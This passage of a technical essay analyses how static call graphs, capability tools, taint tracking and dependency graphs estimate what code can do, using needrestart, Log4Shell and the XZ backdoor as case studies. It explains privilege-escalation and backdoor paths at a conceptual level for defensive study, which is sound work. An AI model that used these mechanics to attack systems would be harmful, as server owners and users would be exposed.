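| Class-hierarchy analysis | 0.9% | 93.1% | 7.3% | 97.6% |
| Control-flow analysis | 21.6% | 58.2% | 44.6% | 62.3% |

Class-hierarchy analysis included nearly every call that occurred in the test runs, but fewer than one in a hundred of the 5 million calls in its graph occurred. Some of the others might occur with different inputs, so the true precision could be higher. Control-flow analysis produced a far smaller graph and missed about four in ten of the observed calls. For a list of capabilities, the figures for functions matter more than those for calls, because a single route to a privileged function is enough to add a capability to the list. An analyst who wants to rule operations out would choose class-hierarchy analysis and accept many false alarms.

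Tests on small, specially written programs can overstate how well a tool works. *CPyGraph* (2026) describes a tool for Python that achieved 100% recall and 91.4% precision on its developers' own benchmark. On a separate set of 112 tiny programs, it found all the expected calls in 103, the same number as an older tool called PyCG. But Helm and colleagues point out that PyCG's recall was only about 70% on five real applications. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports that PyCG found just 49% of the calls that occurred when 39 projects were run.

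Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tested whether code that static analysis reports as unreachable ever runs. They used Joern, a code-analysis tool, to find the functions in two Python programs that no chain of calls seemed to reach, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of these 123 functions ran. In Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 did. They had picked programs for which Joern's results differed from a call graph made by hand, so these rates don't represent Python programs in general. Still, a developer who trusted the analysis would have dismissed as irrelevant five security warnings about asciinema functions that ran.

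A few missing calls caused much of the error, because code reached only through a missing call also disappears from the graph. Adding four calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Sublist3r's main function puts several search-engine classes in a list and then creates an object from each, but Joern failed to connect the list to the classes. Helm and colleagues found an extreme case in a Java program that selected an XML library by name at run time. Several analyses could not resolve the name and produced an empty graph for the library.

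Such omissions are dangerous partly because most tools give no sign of them. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, found 1,459 calls that Java programs made at run time but that were missing from the call graphs built by three widely used tools. The causes included reflection with a class name computed at run time, native methods, and proxies, which are objects a program creates while running to intercept calls. The researchers reported some of the causes to the tools' maintainers. Soot's maintainers confirmed four out of five and fixed three, while WALA's replied that one omission was a deliberate trade-off.

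The choice of tool or settings can decide whether a privileged operation appears in a report. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives an example in which a Java program stores a short function in a variable and calls it later. WALA's call graph included the code that the function runs, while Soot's, with default settings, left it out.

Rafieian and colleagues also modified the tools to print a warning wherever the tools fail to model a pattern. They estimated that warnings developed on one group of programs would cover 74% to 92% of the missing calls in others. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a simpler method that changed "unreachable" to "unknown" if a function's name or surroundings suggested that the graph was incomplete there. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned security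 warnings. Warnings seem more reliable when they come from the place where the analysis failed, and Capslock also handles reflection and native code this way.

These studies cover Java and Python, so they don't measure Capslock's recall. Go programs can't look up a class by name as Java programs can, which removes one source of missing calls. But Go has dynamic dispatch and functions stored in variables, and a good score on small test programs would not show how well Capslock handles these features in large programs.

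### The same code with different rights

Even a perfect call graph would not include the rights that a program runs with. Consider again the function that saves text to a file whose name the caller supplies. Capslock gives it the same label for every user:

| Who runs the program | Capslock's label | Files the function can overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| A guest | `FILES` | The few that the guest may write to |
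| A company's billing service | `FILES` | Those that the service may write to, including billing records |
| Root, the Unix administrator account | `FILES` | Almost any file on the machine, including the list of users |

When a program tries to open a file for writing, the operating system allows or refuses it based on the program's account and the file's settings, neither of which is part of the source code. Capslock can therefore report which operations code can attempt, but not which rights it will have at that point.

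This matters most for `EXEC`, because a program that starts another usually passes on its own rights. If root runs a program that uses `tidytable`, `stty` also runs as root. If an ordinary user can influence where the system looks for `stty`, that user may be able to make root run a different program. Detecting this danger requires following how data moves through the program, as taint tracking does, rather than which functions call each other.

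Capslock is more useful for ruling out effects. If it can analyze all of a package's code and finds no capabilities, the package almost certainly can't open a file or start a program itself, whoever runs it. That conclusion holds for any future deployment with the same code and dependency versions.

But a package with no capabilities can still have a lot of authority through the programs that use its results. A password checker might only compare two pieces of text and return "yes" or "no", which involves no privileged operation, but a mistake in it could let a stranger into every account. Google warns that Capslock can't determine whether a library does its job correctly. An organisation that assigned review tiers by capabilities alone would put the password checker in a lower tier than `tidytable`.

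McClintock and Dethridge recommend that packages need few privileges of their own and let callers pass in objects that provide access to files or other resources. This design makes the analysis more informative. Such a package resembles `cat` rather than `cp`, since its caller decides what it can use.

### Checking again after each change

A team that can't predict what its dependencies will do can check them again whenever they change. Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two revisions of a project. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) automates this check using Capslock's analysis. A developer stores the project's current capabilities in a baseline file. When someone proposes a change, capcheck repeats the analysis. If it finds a new capability, it fails the build and prints the chain of calls responsible. The developer must then remove the call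 or accept the capability by updating the baseline.

Suppose `termsize` originally read the terminal's width from an environment variable and started using `stty` only in a later version. When the developers of `tidytable` adopted that version, their build would fail, so they would learn about the new behaviour before releasing it, without having to predict it.

The check covers only some kinds of change. By default, capcheck reports a capability only when it is new to a package, so once `tidytable` has `EXEC`, capcheck does not report a second, more dangerous use of it. A finer setting reports each new function that can reach an existing capability, but it makes the baseline much larger and more likely to change. git-pkgs also expects most projects to ignore file and network access because they cause too many alerts. Those projects would get no alert about a new function that writes files,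 such as Tymshare's debugging option. If an administrator moves an unchanged program to a more powerful account, capcheck has no new capability to report.

Developers are also extending the approach to other languages. Adam Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes cargo-capslock, an experimental version for Rust that the Rust Foundation built with funding from 2025. It analyses whole programs, not individual packages. Its static mode builds a call graph, as Capslock does. Its run-time mode runs the program and records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system.

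The static mode can't analyse the C library that Rust programs use to make many system calls, so it relies on a table of which system calls each Rust function leads to. Harvey's team generated the table automatically by running test suites, and it is too coarse for some purposes. When they analysed the search tool ripgrep, the static mode couldn't distinguish a request that changes the system from one that only checks whether the output is going to a terminal. The run-time mode avoids such false alarms, but it records only what the program does during that run, and it requires running code that may not be trustworthy.

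### Turning an estimate into permissions

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, a program can use a service only if a policy permits it. A developer who knows what a program needs can write a policy that allows little else, so the estimate limits what the program can do. Many developers grant far too much because exact policies are difficult to write. On 30 November 2025, AWS (2025) released IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool that drafts policies from source code. AI coding assistants can call it while they write a program.

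*IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works in three steps. First, it searches a program's source code for calls to AWS services. Then it looks up the permissions each call needs, including permissions for other services that AWS will contact on the program's behalf. Finally, it combines these permissions into a policy and records which line of code led to each one.

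The lookup matters because the code may not mention every permission it needs. In the team's example, a program uploads a file to a bucket, which is a storage area in AWS's S3 service. The bucket has encryption turned on, so S3 has to get a key from another service. The program needs permission for that too, even though its code doesn't mention encryption. Claude Opus 4.6, an older language model that the team tested for comparison, left out a permission of this kind in all but one of its attempts at one benchmark.

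Filieri and colleagues tested the tool on ten small applications, each in four programming languages. To find the smallest policy that worked, they removed permissions until an application failed. The tool's policies were sufficient for nine of the ten and allowed between 2.2 and 4.4 times as many actions as the smallest policy, depending on the language. The best combination of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many. The tenth application failed because the tool's table of connections between services lacked an entry, which the team later added.

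They also tried the tool on 12 components of a larger chatbot application. Its policies worked for 11, and the chatbot developers' own policies allowed 1.6 times as many actions on average. The remaining component called AWS through a helper library that the tool did not recognise. The tool also misses calls made through reflection.

Like Capslock, the tool is better at identifying operations than their targets. In the S3 example, the program reads the bucket's name from a setting that an administrator chooses at deployment. The tool can't determine the name from the code, so its policy permits uploads to any bucket, and AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* advises developers to review and narrow the policy. If they don't, and an administrator later enters the name of a bucket that holds billing records, the program may be able to overwrite them without anyone granting a new permission. In August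 2026 AWS extended the tool to Terraform plan files, which describe the cloud resources a team intends to create (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). That helps with the permissions needed to set up a bucket, but a running program may still receive the bucket's name from a setting.

### Judging a package by the program that uses it

A package's capabilities cover everything it can do for any caller, while most programs use only part of the package. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that assesses a Python package in relation to one particular program. The tool finds the package functions that the program refers to, and a language model writes a short test that calls them. The tool then runs the test in an isolated sandbox and records network connections, new processes, file changes and attempts to read sensitive settings. It also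 runs some conventional static checks.

Because harmless packages often use files and networks too, Preflight compares the new version of a package with an earlier one where it can. If F(*P*, *A*) is the set of behaviours it observes when it tests package *P* for program *A*, the new behaviours are

Δ = F(*P*new, *A*) \ F(*P*old, *A*),

that is, everything in the first set that is not in the second.

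Attackers compromised version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many different language models. Jandali and colleagues used Preflight to check that release for two programs, one that only sent requests to models and one that ran LiteLLM's proxy server, which passes on requests from other programs. Preflight judged the release clean for the first program and malicious for the second, because only the second reached the compromised code, a difference that a verdict on the package alone could not reflect.

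Preflight also classified compromised releases of three other packages as malicious. In two of them, the attack appeared only when the test called the functions that the program used, not when it merely loaded the package. The third result is less convincing because two of the three network destinations it rested on belonged to the sandbox itself. Without those two, Preflight's rules would have produced a verdict of "suspicious".

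None of 100 harmless packages caused a false alarm. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Preflight can also miss behaviour that depends on unusual inputs, plug-ins or the machine it runs on. The sandbox doesn't show what the same calls could do in a program running as root, because it runs the package without administrator rights and with most system files locked.

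Preflight comes closer than Capslock to estimating what code can do in one deployment, but it can only do this once the program that uses the package exists. Its certificate applies only to one version of the program and the exact versions of its dependencies. If the developers of the LiteLLM client later add a proxy server, the certificate will no longer match, and they will have to run the check again.

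## needrestart, Log4j and taint tracking

Capslock can report that a package may start other programs, but not whether a stranger can influence which ones. Taint tracking looks for this influence by following untrusted data. In a library, that data usually arrives through a caller, which may not exist yet when the author writes the library. In November 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed such a flaw in needrestart, a tool that passed data from ordinary users to a library designed for safe input.

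### How the flaw arose

The library, Module::ScanDeps (ScanDeps), lists the other files that a Perl script needs. It dates from 2002 and 2003. One use, according to Tang's *README* (2003), is to package a script and everything it needs as an executable program. A developer doing that would normally scan their own script.

needrestart is a maintenance tool for Linux servers. When an update replaces a shared library, programs that are already running keep using the old version until they restart, and needrestart finds those programs. Thomas Liske released the first version on 29 March 2013. Version 0.8, released on 27 April 2014, could also check programs written in scripting languages, and for Perl it used ScanDeps, according to needrestart's *ChangeLog* (2014).

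needrestart runs as root and checks every running program, including those that ordinary users have started. When it found a Perl program, it had ScanDeps scan the program's script, whose name and contents were under that user's control. ScanDeps handled some of this data in ways that could cause parts of it to run as commands. An ordinary user of the server could therefore run commands as root.

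Until 2021, people who wanted needrestart on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, had to install it themselves. Ubuntu's developers then considered including it on every new server. They first had to approve the tool and its dependencies, which they did in Ehrhardt's *[MIR] needrestart + dependencies*, a public review thread. According to the request, nobody had reported a vulnerability in needrestart or ScanDeps. Dan Streetman, who reviewed needrestart, noted that it did not run a daemon (a permanent background program) as root, and concluded that it did not need a security review. Needrestart does exit when its work is done, but the test Streetman proposed in the same thread started it with `sudo`, which runs a program as root.

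Matthias Klose approved ScanDeps as "A small library to scan code for imports", and later asked why needrestart needed it at all. The important question was who could write to the files that ScanDeps would scan. Ehrhardt asked a similar question about another dependency, Module::Find, and found that the files it loads were as well protected as the files a program would load anyway. Nobody recorded the same check for ScanDeps, which would have shown that any user of the server could write the script.

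On 26 March 2021, after the review was complete, Ledkov (2021), in *[FFe] ubuntu-server to recommend needrestart*, asked for needrestart to be included in the default server installation. It was included from Ubuntu 21.04 onward and ran each time the package manager finished installing or updating software. Ubuntu hoped this would bring security fixes into effect sooner.

Qualys found the flaw after its researchers saw the message "Scanning processes..." during an upgrade and wondered whether root was scanning other users' programs. Its advisory, *Local Privilege Escalations in needrestart* (2024), dates the flaw to version 0.8, so it lasted more than ten and a half years. The advisory also describes similar flaws in how needrestart handled Python and Ruby programs. Jakub Wilk had reported another flaw in the Python code in 2022, but the fix left the others in place.

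It was not obvious which project was at fault. Qualys first listed the Perl flaw as a vulnerability in ScanDeps, but noted that the library may never have been meant to read files that an attacker controls. needrestart later received a separate entry for passing it such files. Writing for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, eslerm (2024) explained in *Needrestart local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* that the library's flaw alone gave nobody root access. The library's *Changes* (2024) file lists safer replacements for the dangerous operations, made in version 1.36, and needrestart's *ChangeLog* (2025) records that version 3.8 stopped using ScanDeps. Either change would have closed this route to root.

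### Following the data

CodeQL, the analysis tool behind GitHub's code scanning, is one of the best known for taint tracking. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains the method and its terms. The tool follows untrusted data from the source where it enters, such as a field in a web request, to a sink, such as an operation that runs a command. It tracks the data through assignments, function parameters and return values, and through operations that build a new value from an old one, so joining tainted text to harmless text gives a tainted result.

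A sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe, such as a check that rejects file names containing unusual characters. The tool stops following the data once it reaches a sanitiser, but a sanitiser that protects one sink may not protect another. Checking file names would not have been enough for needrestart, because ScanDeps could also run text taken from inside the script.

Programs call many library functions that the tool doesn't analyse, because their code is unavailable or would take too long to examine. For these the tool relies on summaries, which are short descriptions of how data passes through a function. The summary for a function that joins two pieces of text might mark the result as tainted if either input is. If a function has no summary, the tool assumes that no taint passes through it and loses track of the data, much as an analysis can overlook code when a call is missing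 from the call graph.

In needrestart, the source is information about a user's running program, including the location of its script. needrestart passes that location to a scanning function in the ScanDeps library, so the function's parameter becomes tainted. ScanDeps then passes the parameter, unsanitised, to an operation that can run a command. A tool that analysed needrestart and ScanDeps together could report the complete flow from source to sink.

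A tool that analysed only needrestart's own code would need a summary of the scanning function, and the obvious summary is that the function takes a script and returns a list of files. With that summary, the tool would report nothing. It would also report nothing if its list of sources contained only web requests, since needrestart's data comes from the operating system. To add that data to the list, somebody would have to realise that whoever starts a program on a shared server controls the details of the running program.

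Perl itself has a form of run-time taint tracking. According to Perl's manual, a program in taint mode may not use data from outside to affect anything else outside, at least not by accident. Programmers can turn the mode on for any program, but Perl turns it on automatically only when a program's real and effective user or group differ, as when an ordinary user starts a program that is set to run with its owner's rights. They did not differ for needrestart, because root started it and it ran as root. The automatic rule guards against the person who starts a program, but the danger to needrestart came from someone whose own program was running at the time.

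### The library with and without its caller

An analyst who examined ScanDeps in early April 2014, just before needrestart adopted it, would have had no caller that connected it to untrusted data. The result of the analysis depends on what the analyst assumes about callers:

| | ScanDeps alone | A developer packages their own script | needrestart checks a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the script | Unknown | The developer | Any user of the server |
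| Operations that can run commands | Present | Present | Present |
| Result of taint tracking | Sinks but no known source | No complete flow, if the tool trusts the developer's files | A complete flow |
| Rights the code runs with | Unknown | The developer's | Root's |

The library's code is the same in every column. Reporting "no complete flow" for the library alone would be accurate, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean the library is safe.

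An analyst can avoid that misunderstanding by treating the library's own parameters as sources. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes a CodeQL query that does this for JavaScript, reporting any library parameter that can end up in a command. The query leaves out parameters whose names suggest that they are meant to hold commands. For ScanDeps, the result of such an analysis would amount to a conditional statement:

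*If an untrusted person controls the script that ScanDeps scans, that person can run commands with the caller's rights.*

Like any conditional bound, the statement doesn't depend on who the future callers are, and it shows their developers what to check. In 2014, it would have led Liske to ask whether anyone but root could control the scripts that needrestart scanned. Liske, who had designed the tool to examine every running program, was well placed to answer.

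The library's maintainers could also have responded to the result by removing the dangerous operations, without forecasting how the library would be used. According to Qualys' timeline, Ubuntu's security team opened a private workspace with them on 18 October 2024, and version 1.36, which contains the fix, is dated 21 October. A change that takes a few days is worth making even if nobody can say whether a privileged program will ever use the library. Removing the dangerous operation doesn't work for a function whose purpose is to run commands, so its author can only document the condition and rely on callers to respect it.

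The disadvantage of treating every parameter as untrusted is that it produces many warnings. Many libraries open files or start programs at a caller's request, and most callers choose those files and programs themselves. If a function never receives untrusted data, a conditional warning about it is an over-estimate, but the function's author can't tell which warnings are over-estimates when they appear.

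### Log4j and text that was not inert

Log4j is a Java library for keeping logs. A web service might use it to record failed logins, including the user names people typed. Log4j also looked for special expressions in the text it logged and replaced them with other information, although programmers generally assumed that it only stored the text. Some of these expressions used JNDI, a Java interface that finds data and resources by name and can contact other machines.

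On 10 December 2021, Goers (2021) announced for the Apache project, in *CVE-2021-44228*, that someone who controlled the text of a log message could make Log4j fetch code from a remote server and run it if message lookup substitution was switched on. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, had gone unnoticed since 2013, according to JFrog's *How to prevent the next log4j style zero day vulnerability*. Wilburn and Schmidt (2022), in *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries*, attribute part of the damage to the large number of products that included Log4j. By 14 December, GitHub (2021) had sent more than 175,000 alerts and pull requests about the flaw.

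Log4j's developers needed less foresight than those of ScanDeps. Applications routinely log text from strangers, so assuming that every message was untrusted would have been fairly accurate. The sink was more surprising, because few people would expect one behind a function that writes to a log.

CodeQL already had a suitable sink on its list. CodeQL's *JNDI lookup with user-controlled name*, a help page archived in October 2021, warns that a name chosen by a user can point to a malicious server. Whether the tool could connect that sink to a log message depended on which code it analysed and what else was on its lists:

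| Code analysed | Source it would need | How it would reach the sink | Sink it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j alone | The text passed to Log4j's logging functions | Through Log4j's own code | The JNDI lookup |
| An application and Log4j together | A web request or other outside data | Through both programs' code | The JNDI lookup |
| An application without Log4j's code | A web request or other outside data | Through the application's code | The logging functions themselves |

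The last row describes the usual way of scanning an application, in which the tool has to treat ordinary logging calls as places where an outsider could run code. Hardly anyone would have set it up to do that before knowing about the flaw. GitHub published an experimental CodeQL query for Log4j only after the disclosure.

One user's attempts to detect the flaw show how the other two rows can fail. In GitHub's *Need help on JNDI injection query*, the user describes running CodeQL's existing JNDI query on a small project with a vulnerable version of Log4j. It found nothing. The project read its text from the command line, which the query did not count as a source because a remote attacker can't reach it. After the user added local input as a source, CodeQL found a simple JNDI lookup in another test but still missed the one in Log4j, because it extracts only limited information about a project's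 dependencies. The user then analysed Log4j's own code with a new query that looked for a path from a logging function to the lookup, but it also found nothing. The thread doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that Log4j chooses the kind of lookup at run time, which is hard for static analysis to follow.

*How CodeQL and LGTM Uncovered a Log4j2 0‑Day*, by Programmer DD, offers some contrary evidence. It describes a scan on LGTM, a website that ran CodeQL, in which the standard rule flagged Log4j's code. The account gives few details and doesn't establish that anyone saw the warning before December 2021. A taint tool with logged text as a source, JNDI as a sink and good coverage of the code between them could probably have found the flaw, but the usual settings had only the JNDI sink.

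A warning might not have been enough, because the JNDI feature also worked in Log4j's configuration files, which administrators write. A developer thinking of that use could have dismissed the warning as describing intended behaviour.

### How many flaws taint tools find

Gaps in the lists also cause ordinary misses. *InspectJS* (2021) gives the example of a JavaScript function for updating database records. CodeQL did not list the function as a sink, so it would have missed unsafe uses of it. CodeQL's maintainers have since added the function. Other misses are deliberate. *PoCGen* (2025) notes that CodeQL is designed to keep false alarms low, even if that means missing some flows. The PoCGen system, which writes test exploits for known vulnerabilities, therefore tries CodeQL's standard rules first and, if those find nothing, uses a longer list of sinks and propagation rules.

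Several research groups have used language models to fill in the lists. IRIS asks a model which of a project's functions are sources and which are sinks, then passes the answers to CodeQL, which does the tracking. Its developers tested it on CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark of known flaws in 120 Java projects. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the flaws (46%), while CodeQL with its standard lists found 27 (23%). Both used the same tracking engine, so about half of the flaws IRIS found depended on better lists.

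A list inferred by a model can include functions that exist only in one project, which no general list would cover. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes AdaTaint, a system that also uses a project's documentation and change history, and checks the model's suggestions against the code. Such a system might identify from needrestart's documentation that needrestart scans other users' programs. Benchmarks of web applications don't show whether it would then mark those users' scripts as untrusted.

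QLCoder gives the model a larger role: writing a complete CodeQL query to find a known flaw from its public description. *Less Is More* reports a success rate of 53.4% on CWE-Bench-Java, which is not directly comparable with IRIS's 46% because IRIS isn't given a specific flaw to look for. *QLCoder* (2025) reports success for 31 of 48 path-traversal flaws, in which an outsider makes a program open the wrong file, and for 12 of 20 code-injection flaws, but for only one of four authentication flaws and neither of two flaws involving missing authorisation. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a forgotten check leaves no trail of tainted data to follow.

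QLCoder's developers also looked at 65 Java flaws from 2025. IRIS supported 11 categories of flaw that September, and they could use it on only 24 of the 65. A benchmark score for the supported categories doesn't measure how well IRIS handles the others.

Newer models improved IRIS mainly by reducing false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) replaced IRIS's original model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded. For command injection, the category closest to the needrestart flaw, IRIS's precision rose from 6% to 20%, so a reviewer would read five warnings for each real flaw instead of sixteen or seventeen. The stronger model did not substantially raise the share of flaws that specialised systems such as IRIS found. On Java, IRIS found about as many flaws as Codex, a general coding agent with no built-in taint engine. For path traversal, CodeQL with its standard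 rules found at most three flaws that no other method did.

General agents may therefore replace many of the specialised tools, but they would still need the information that needrestart's reviewers lacked. An agent that sees only ScanDeps has no more evidence about future callers than CodeQL does.

Another reason for caution is that the benchmarks are old. The two most widely used JavaScript datasets contain no flaws from after 2022. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) offers a replacement with 1,159 flaws in 965 packages, each with a working exploit. It reports that the typical vulnerable package has grown from about 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 to 6,100 in 2026. A tool that did well on the older packages had to track data through far less code.

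Afonso and colleagues treat a package's public functions as the source, so their benchmark suits the analysis of libraries without callers. They count a flaw only if the attacker's data travels from a public function to a sink and has an effect that a test can confirm. The exploit also must not use any ability that would let it produce the effect without the package. For instance, an exploit that runs a command directly is not evidence of a flaw in a package that runs commands.

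A warning's disappearance is weak evidence that the flaw was fixed. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary-looking edits to JavaScript code could remove CodeQL's warning without fixing the flaw. Afonso and colleagues found two packages whose latest releases were still exploitable although the official advisories listed them as fixed. An organisation that lowers a change's review tier because a taint tool reports nothing is likewise treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the code is safe.

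All of these benchmarks use published flaws and measure how often a tool finds them. None measures how often a conditional warning about a library later comes true. To measure that, researchers would have to run a tool on old versions of many libraries and check which of its warnings became real flaws once later code called those libraries.

### Influence and rights

Capslock reports which operations code can reach, and taint tracking shows who can influence them. This affects an estimate of authority because a program that always starts the same harmless command gives an outsider much less authority than one that starts whatever command the outsider supplies.

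How much the outsider gains also depends on rights that the taint analysis doesn't cover. Let *P* be the set of effects that a person can cause by steering the program, and *U* the set of effects they could cause without it. Their gain is what *P* adds to *U*:

G = *P* \ *U*.

For a developer who scans their own script with ScanDeps, G is empty, because they can already run any command the script could trigger. If an ordinary user ran needrestart only on their own programs, G would be empty too. When root runs it on everyone's programs, G contains everything root can do and the user can't. The data takes the same path through the code whether the user or root runs needrestart, so a taint tool would report the same flow.

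For Log4j, *U* is very small, since a stranger on the internet normally has no rights on the server. *P* depends on how the service runs. *Log4shell*, an analysis of the flaw and the defences against it, found that restricting outgoing network connections would have protected servers effectively. An administrator who had set such restrictions for other reasons could have removed the remote download from *P* without changing Log4j or knowing that the flaw existed.

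A conditional warning leaves both sets to be filled in for each deployment. ScanDeps's author could have worked out that its caller's rights were at stake, but not that the caller would be root. Even Liske, who knew in 2014 that needrestart ran as root, could not have known how many servers would eventually run it. Ubuntu's decision in 2021 spread the flaw to every new Ubuntu server, but it didn't change the flow of data or the rights of the process, so a taint report would have been the same before and after.

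## XZ Utils and dependency graphs

No list of ScanDeps' users would have included needrestart before April 2014, but after that anyone could have found the connection in a dependency graph. A dependency graph shows which programs currently use a library. A list of package capabilities can't show this, and neither can a taint report on the library alone. But there are several ways to draw the graph, and in early 2024 they produced different results for XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing data.

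### How a compression library reached the SSH server

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines. On Linux, the SSH server is usually OpenSSH's `sshd`. It starts with root privileges because it must be able to log in any user, and it accepts connections from anyone who can reach the machine. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's compression library, liblzma, but on some systems `sshd` loaded it anyway because of two unrelated decisions.

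Debian and several other Linux distributions (collections of packaged software built around Linux) modified OpenSSH so that `sshd` could notify systemd when it was ready. systemd starts and supervises other programs on most Linux systems. The notification is one short text message, but the modified `sshd` sent it by calling a function in systemd's library, libsystemd.

libsystemd has other jobs too, such as handling systemd's logs. These logs can use XZ compression, so systemd's developers had made liblzma one of the libraries that libsystemd needed. When Linux starts a program, it normally loads every library the program needs, then every library that those libraries need. Each time `sshd` started, Linux therefore loaded liblzma along with it, although `sshd` had no logs to decompress.

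A loaded library has all the rights of the program that loads it, and it can run code at start-up even if the program never calls it. Whoever controlled liblzma could therefore control `sshd`. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had planted a backdoor in XZ. He had investigated because SSH logins had become slow, taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 in one test. Most distributions that had adopted the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had done so only in pre-release software. For example, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-3094*, the backdoor reached only a staging area for the next release.

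XZ's developers had no part in either decision that connected their library to `sshd`. The distributions wanted a status message, and systemd's developers wanted compressed logs. Together, these decisions created an unplanned path from the library to a privileged process.

A forecast that liblzma would one day run as root would have been correct even without `sshd`. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists other software that already used XZ, including the Linux kernel and the package installers dpkg and rpm, which normally run as root. Unlike the installers, `sshd` could be contacted by strangers over the internet. A forecast that gave only the account liblzma would run under would have left this out.

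### Three graphs of the same software

An arrow in a dependency graph can mean that a project's own code uses a library, that a distribution's package requires another package, or that a running program has loaded a library. For a Debian system in early 2024, the three graphs looked like this:

| Level | What an arrow means | Path from the SSH server to liblzma |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream source (the original project's code) | The project's code uses the library | None |
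| Distribution package | Installing one package requires the other | `openssh-server` → `libsystemd0` → `liblzma5` |
| Running process | The program has loaded the library | `sshd` → libsystemd → liblzma |

The dependency path from OpenSSH to liblzma first appears at the package level. An analyst who read only OpenSSH's source code would correctly have found no connection to liblzma. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the attack, describes the dependency as one that distributions impose indirectly. Distributions that left OpenSSH unmodified had no arrow from `openssh-server` to libsystemd in their package graphs, so whether the SSH server depends on liblzma varies by distribution and version.

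Even the package graph only approximates what runs. One package can contain several programs that load different libraries, and an administrator's settings can make a program load extra modules. The third graph avoids these errors because it records what one process has loaded, but an analyst can draw it only for a machine that already exists.

The function that notifies systemd writes a message to a local address and compresses nothing, so a precise call graph of the modified `sshd` would contain no route through that function to liblzma. A tool that judged libraries by calls alone could therefore have reported liblzma as unreachable and badly underestimated its authority, even with an accurate record of the calls `sshd` normally makes.

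*MergeShuffle* (2026) shows that `sshd` needed little of liblzma. The researchers started an SSH server with the compromised library, logged in normally and recorded which parts of the library's file the server used. They built a new copy from only those parts, which removed the malicious code. One kind of login doesn't exercise everything, so the method might also remove code that a server needs only in unusual circumstances. It also can't help someone who is writing a library, because it requires a working server to observe.

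Before the attack, an analyst could have traced dependencies backwards from liblzma to the SSH server in two steps in Debian's package graph. But the same search would have returned many other packages. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) repeats an estimate that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ, and nothing in such a long list would have distinguished `openssh-server` from a game that compresses its saved files.

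To shorten the list, the analyst would have to add information about rights. Suppose *R* is the set of programs that start as root or accept connections from strangers. The privileged users of a library *v* are then

Priv(*v*) = { *r* in *R* : the graph contains a path from *r* to *v* }.

A computer can work this out quickly, even for a whole distribution. Compiling *R* is harder, because package dependencies don't record which account a program will run under. Some of that information is in systemd's service files, and the rest depends on what administrators do. The result would also overestimate in one respect, since some programs in Priv(*v*) may load the library only when someone turns on an optional feature.

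### Removing the path

systemd's developers had begun to remove the path before anyone disclosed the backdoor. Solar Designer (2024), replying to Freund's announcement on the same mailing list, traced the change to a proposal of 29 February that the developers accepted on 5 March. With this change, libsystemd loads compression libraries only when it needs them. A program that reads a log compressed with XZ still loads liblzma, but one that only sends a notification doesn't.

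The systemd project had switched to loading some libraries on demand to save space in the small disk images that Linux uses while starting up. A systemd developer explained on Fedora's development list that the project had usually made this change for libraries that were large or had many dependencies of their own. Compression libraries are small and have none, so the change had not seemed important for them. Neither criterion measures the rights that a library gets from the program that loads it.

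OpenSSH's developers removed a different link by writing their own code for notifying systemd, so that `sshd` would not need libsystemd. In April Solar Designer reported that they planned to include it in version 9.8. Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's lead developers, said he had long recommended this approach to projects that used libsystemd only for notifications.

But other paths may remain after one is removed. Poettering warned that libselinux, a library for SELinux, a system of additional access rules, also loaded liblzma. `sshd` could load libselinux through the modules that check users' passwords, so Poettering thought `sshd` would remain exposed with or without systemd. Solar Designer checked a few systems on which libsystemd loaded liblzma and found that libselinux did not load it there. Solar Designer thought that systems with the libselinux route probably existed too, but that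 this route would have loaded liblzma too late in the start-up process for this backdoor, though perhaps not for a different one.

On-demand loading also makes the dependency graph less complete. *Identifying dependencies used via dlopen()* (Alden, 2024) explains that a program's file normally lists the libraries it needs, and packaging tools read that list to work out dependencies between packages. A library the program loads later isn't on the list. By April 2024, systemd loaded 21 libraries this way. Poettering proposed recording their names in a separate part of the file, which would help only if other projects adopted the convention and packaging tools read the names.

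Some developers preferred to have Linux itself support optional libraries. Florian Weimer pointed out on Fedora's mailing list that this would achieve little if Linux loaded every optional library it found at start-up, because libraries that are always installed would always be loaded. The benefit comes from loading a library only when a program calls it.

Luca Boccassi changed Debian's systemd package to recommend zstd, the compression library that current logs use, and only to suggest the libraries needed for older logs, including liblzma. This greatly reduced liblzma's authority, but the library could still run as root if an administrator read an old log as root. That remaining authority became easier to overlook because a dependency graph drawn only from required packages would no longer include liblzma under libsystemd.

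### How earlier rankings placed XZ

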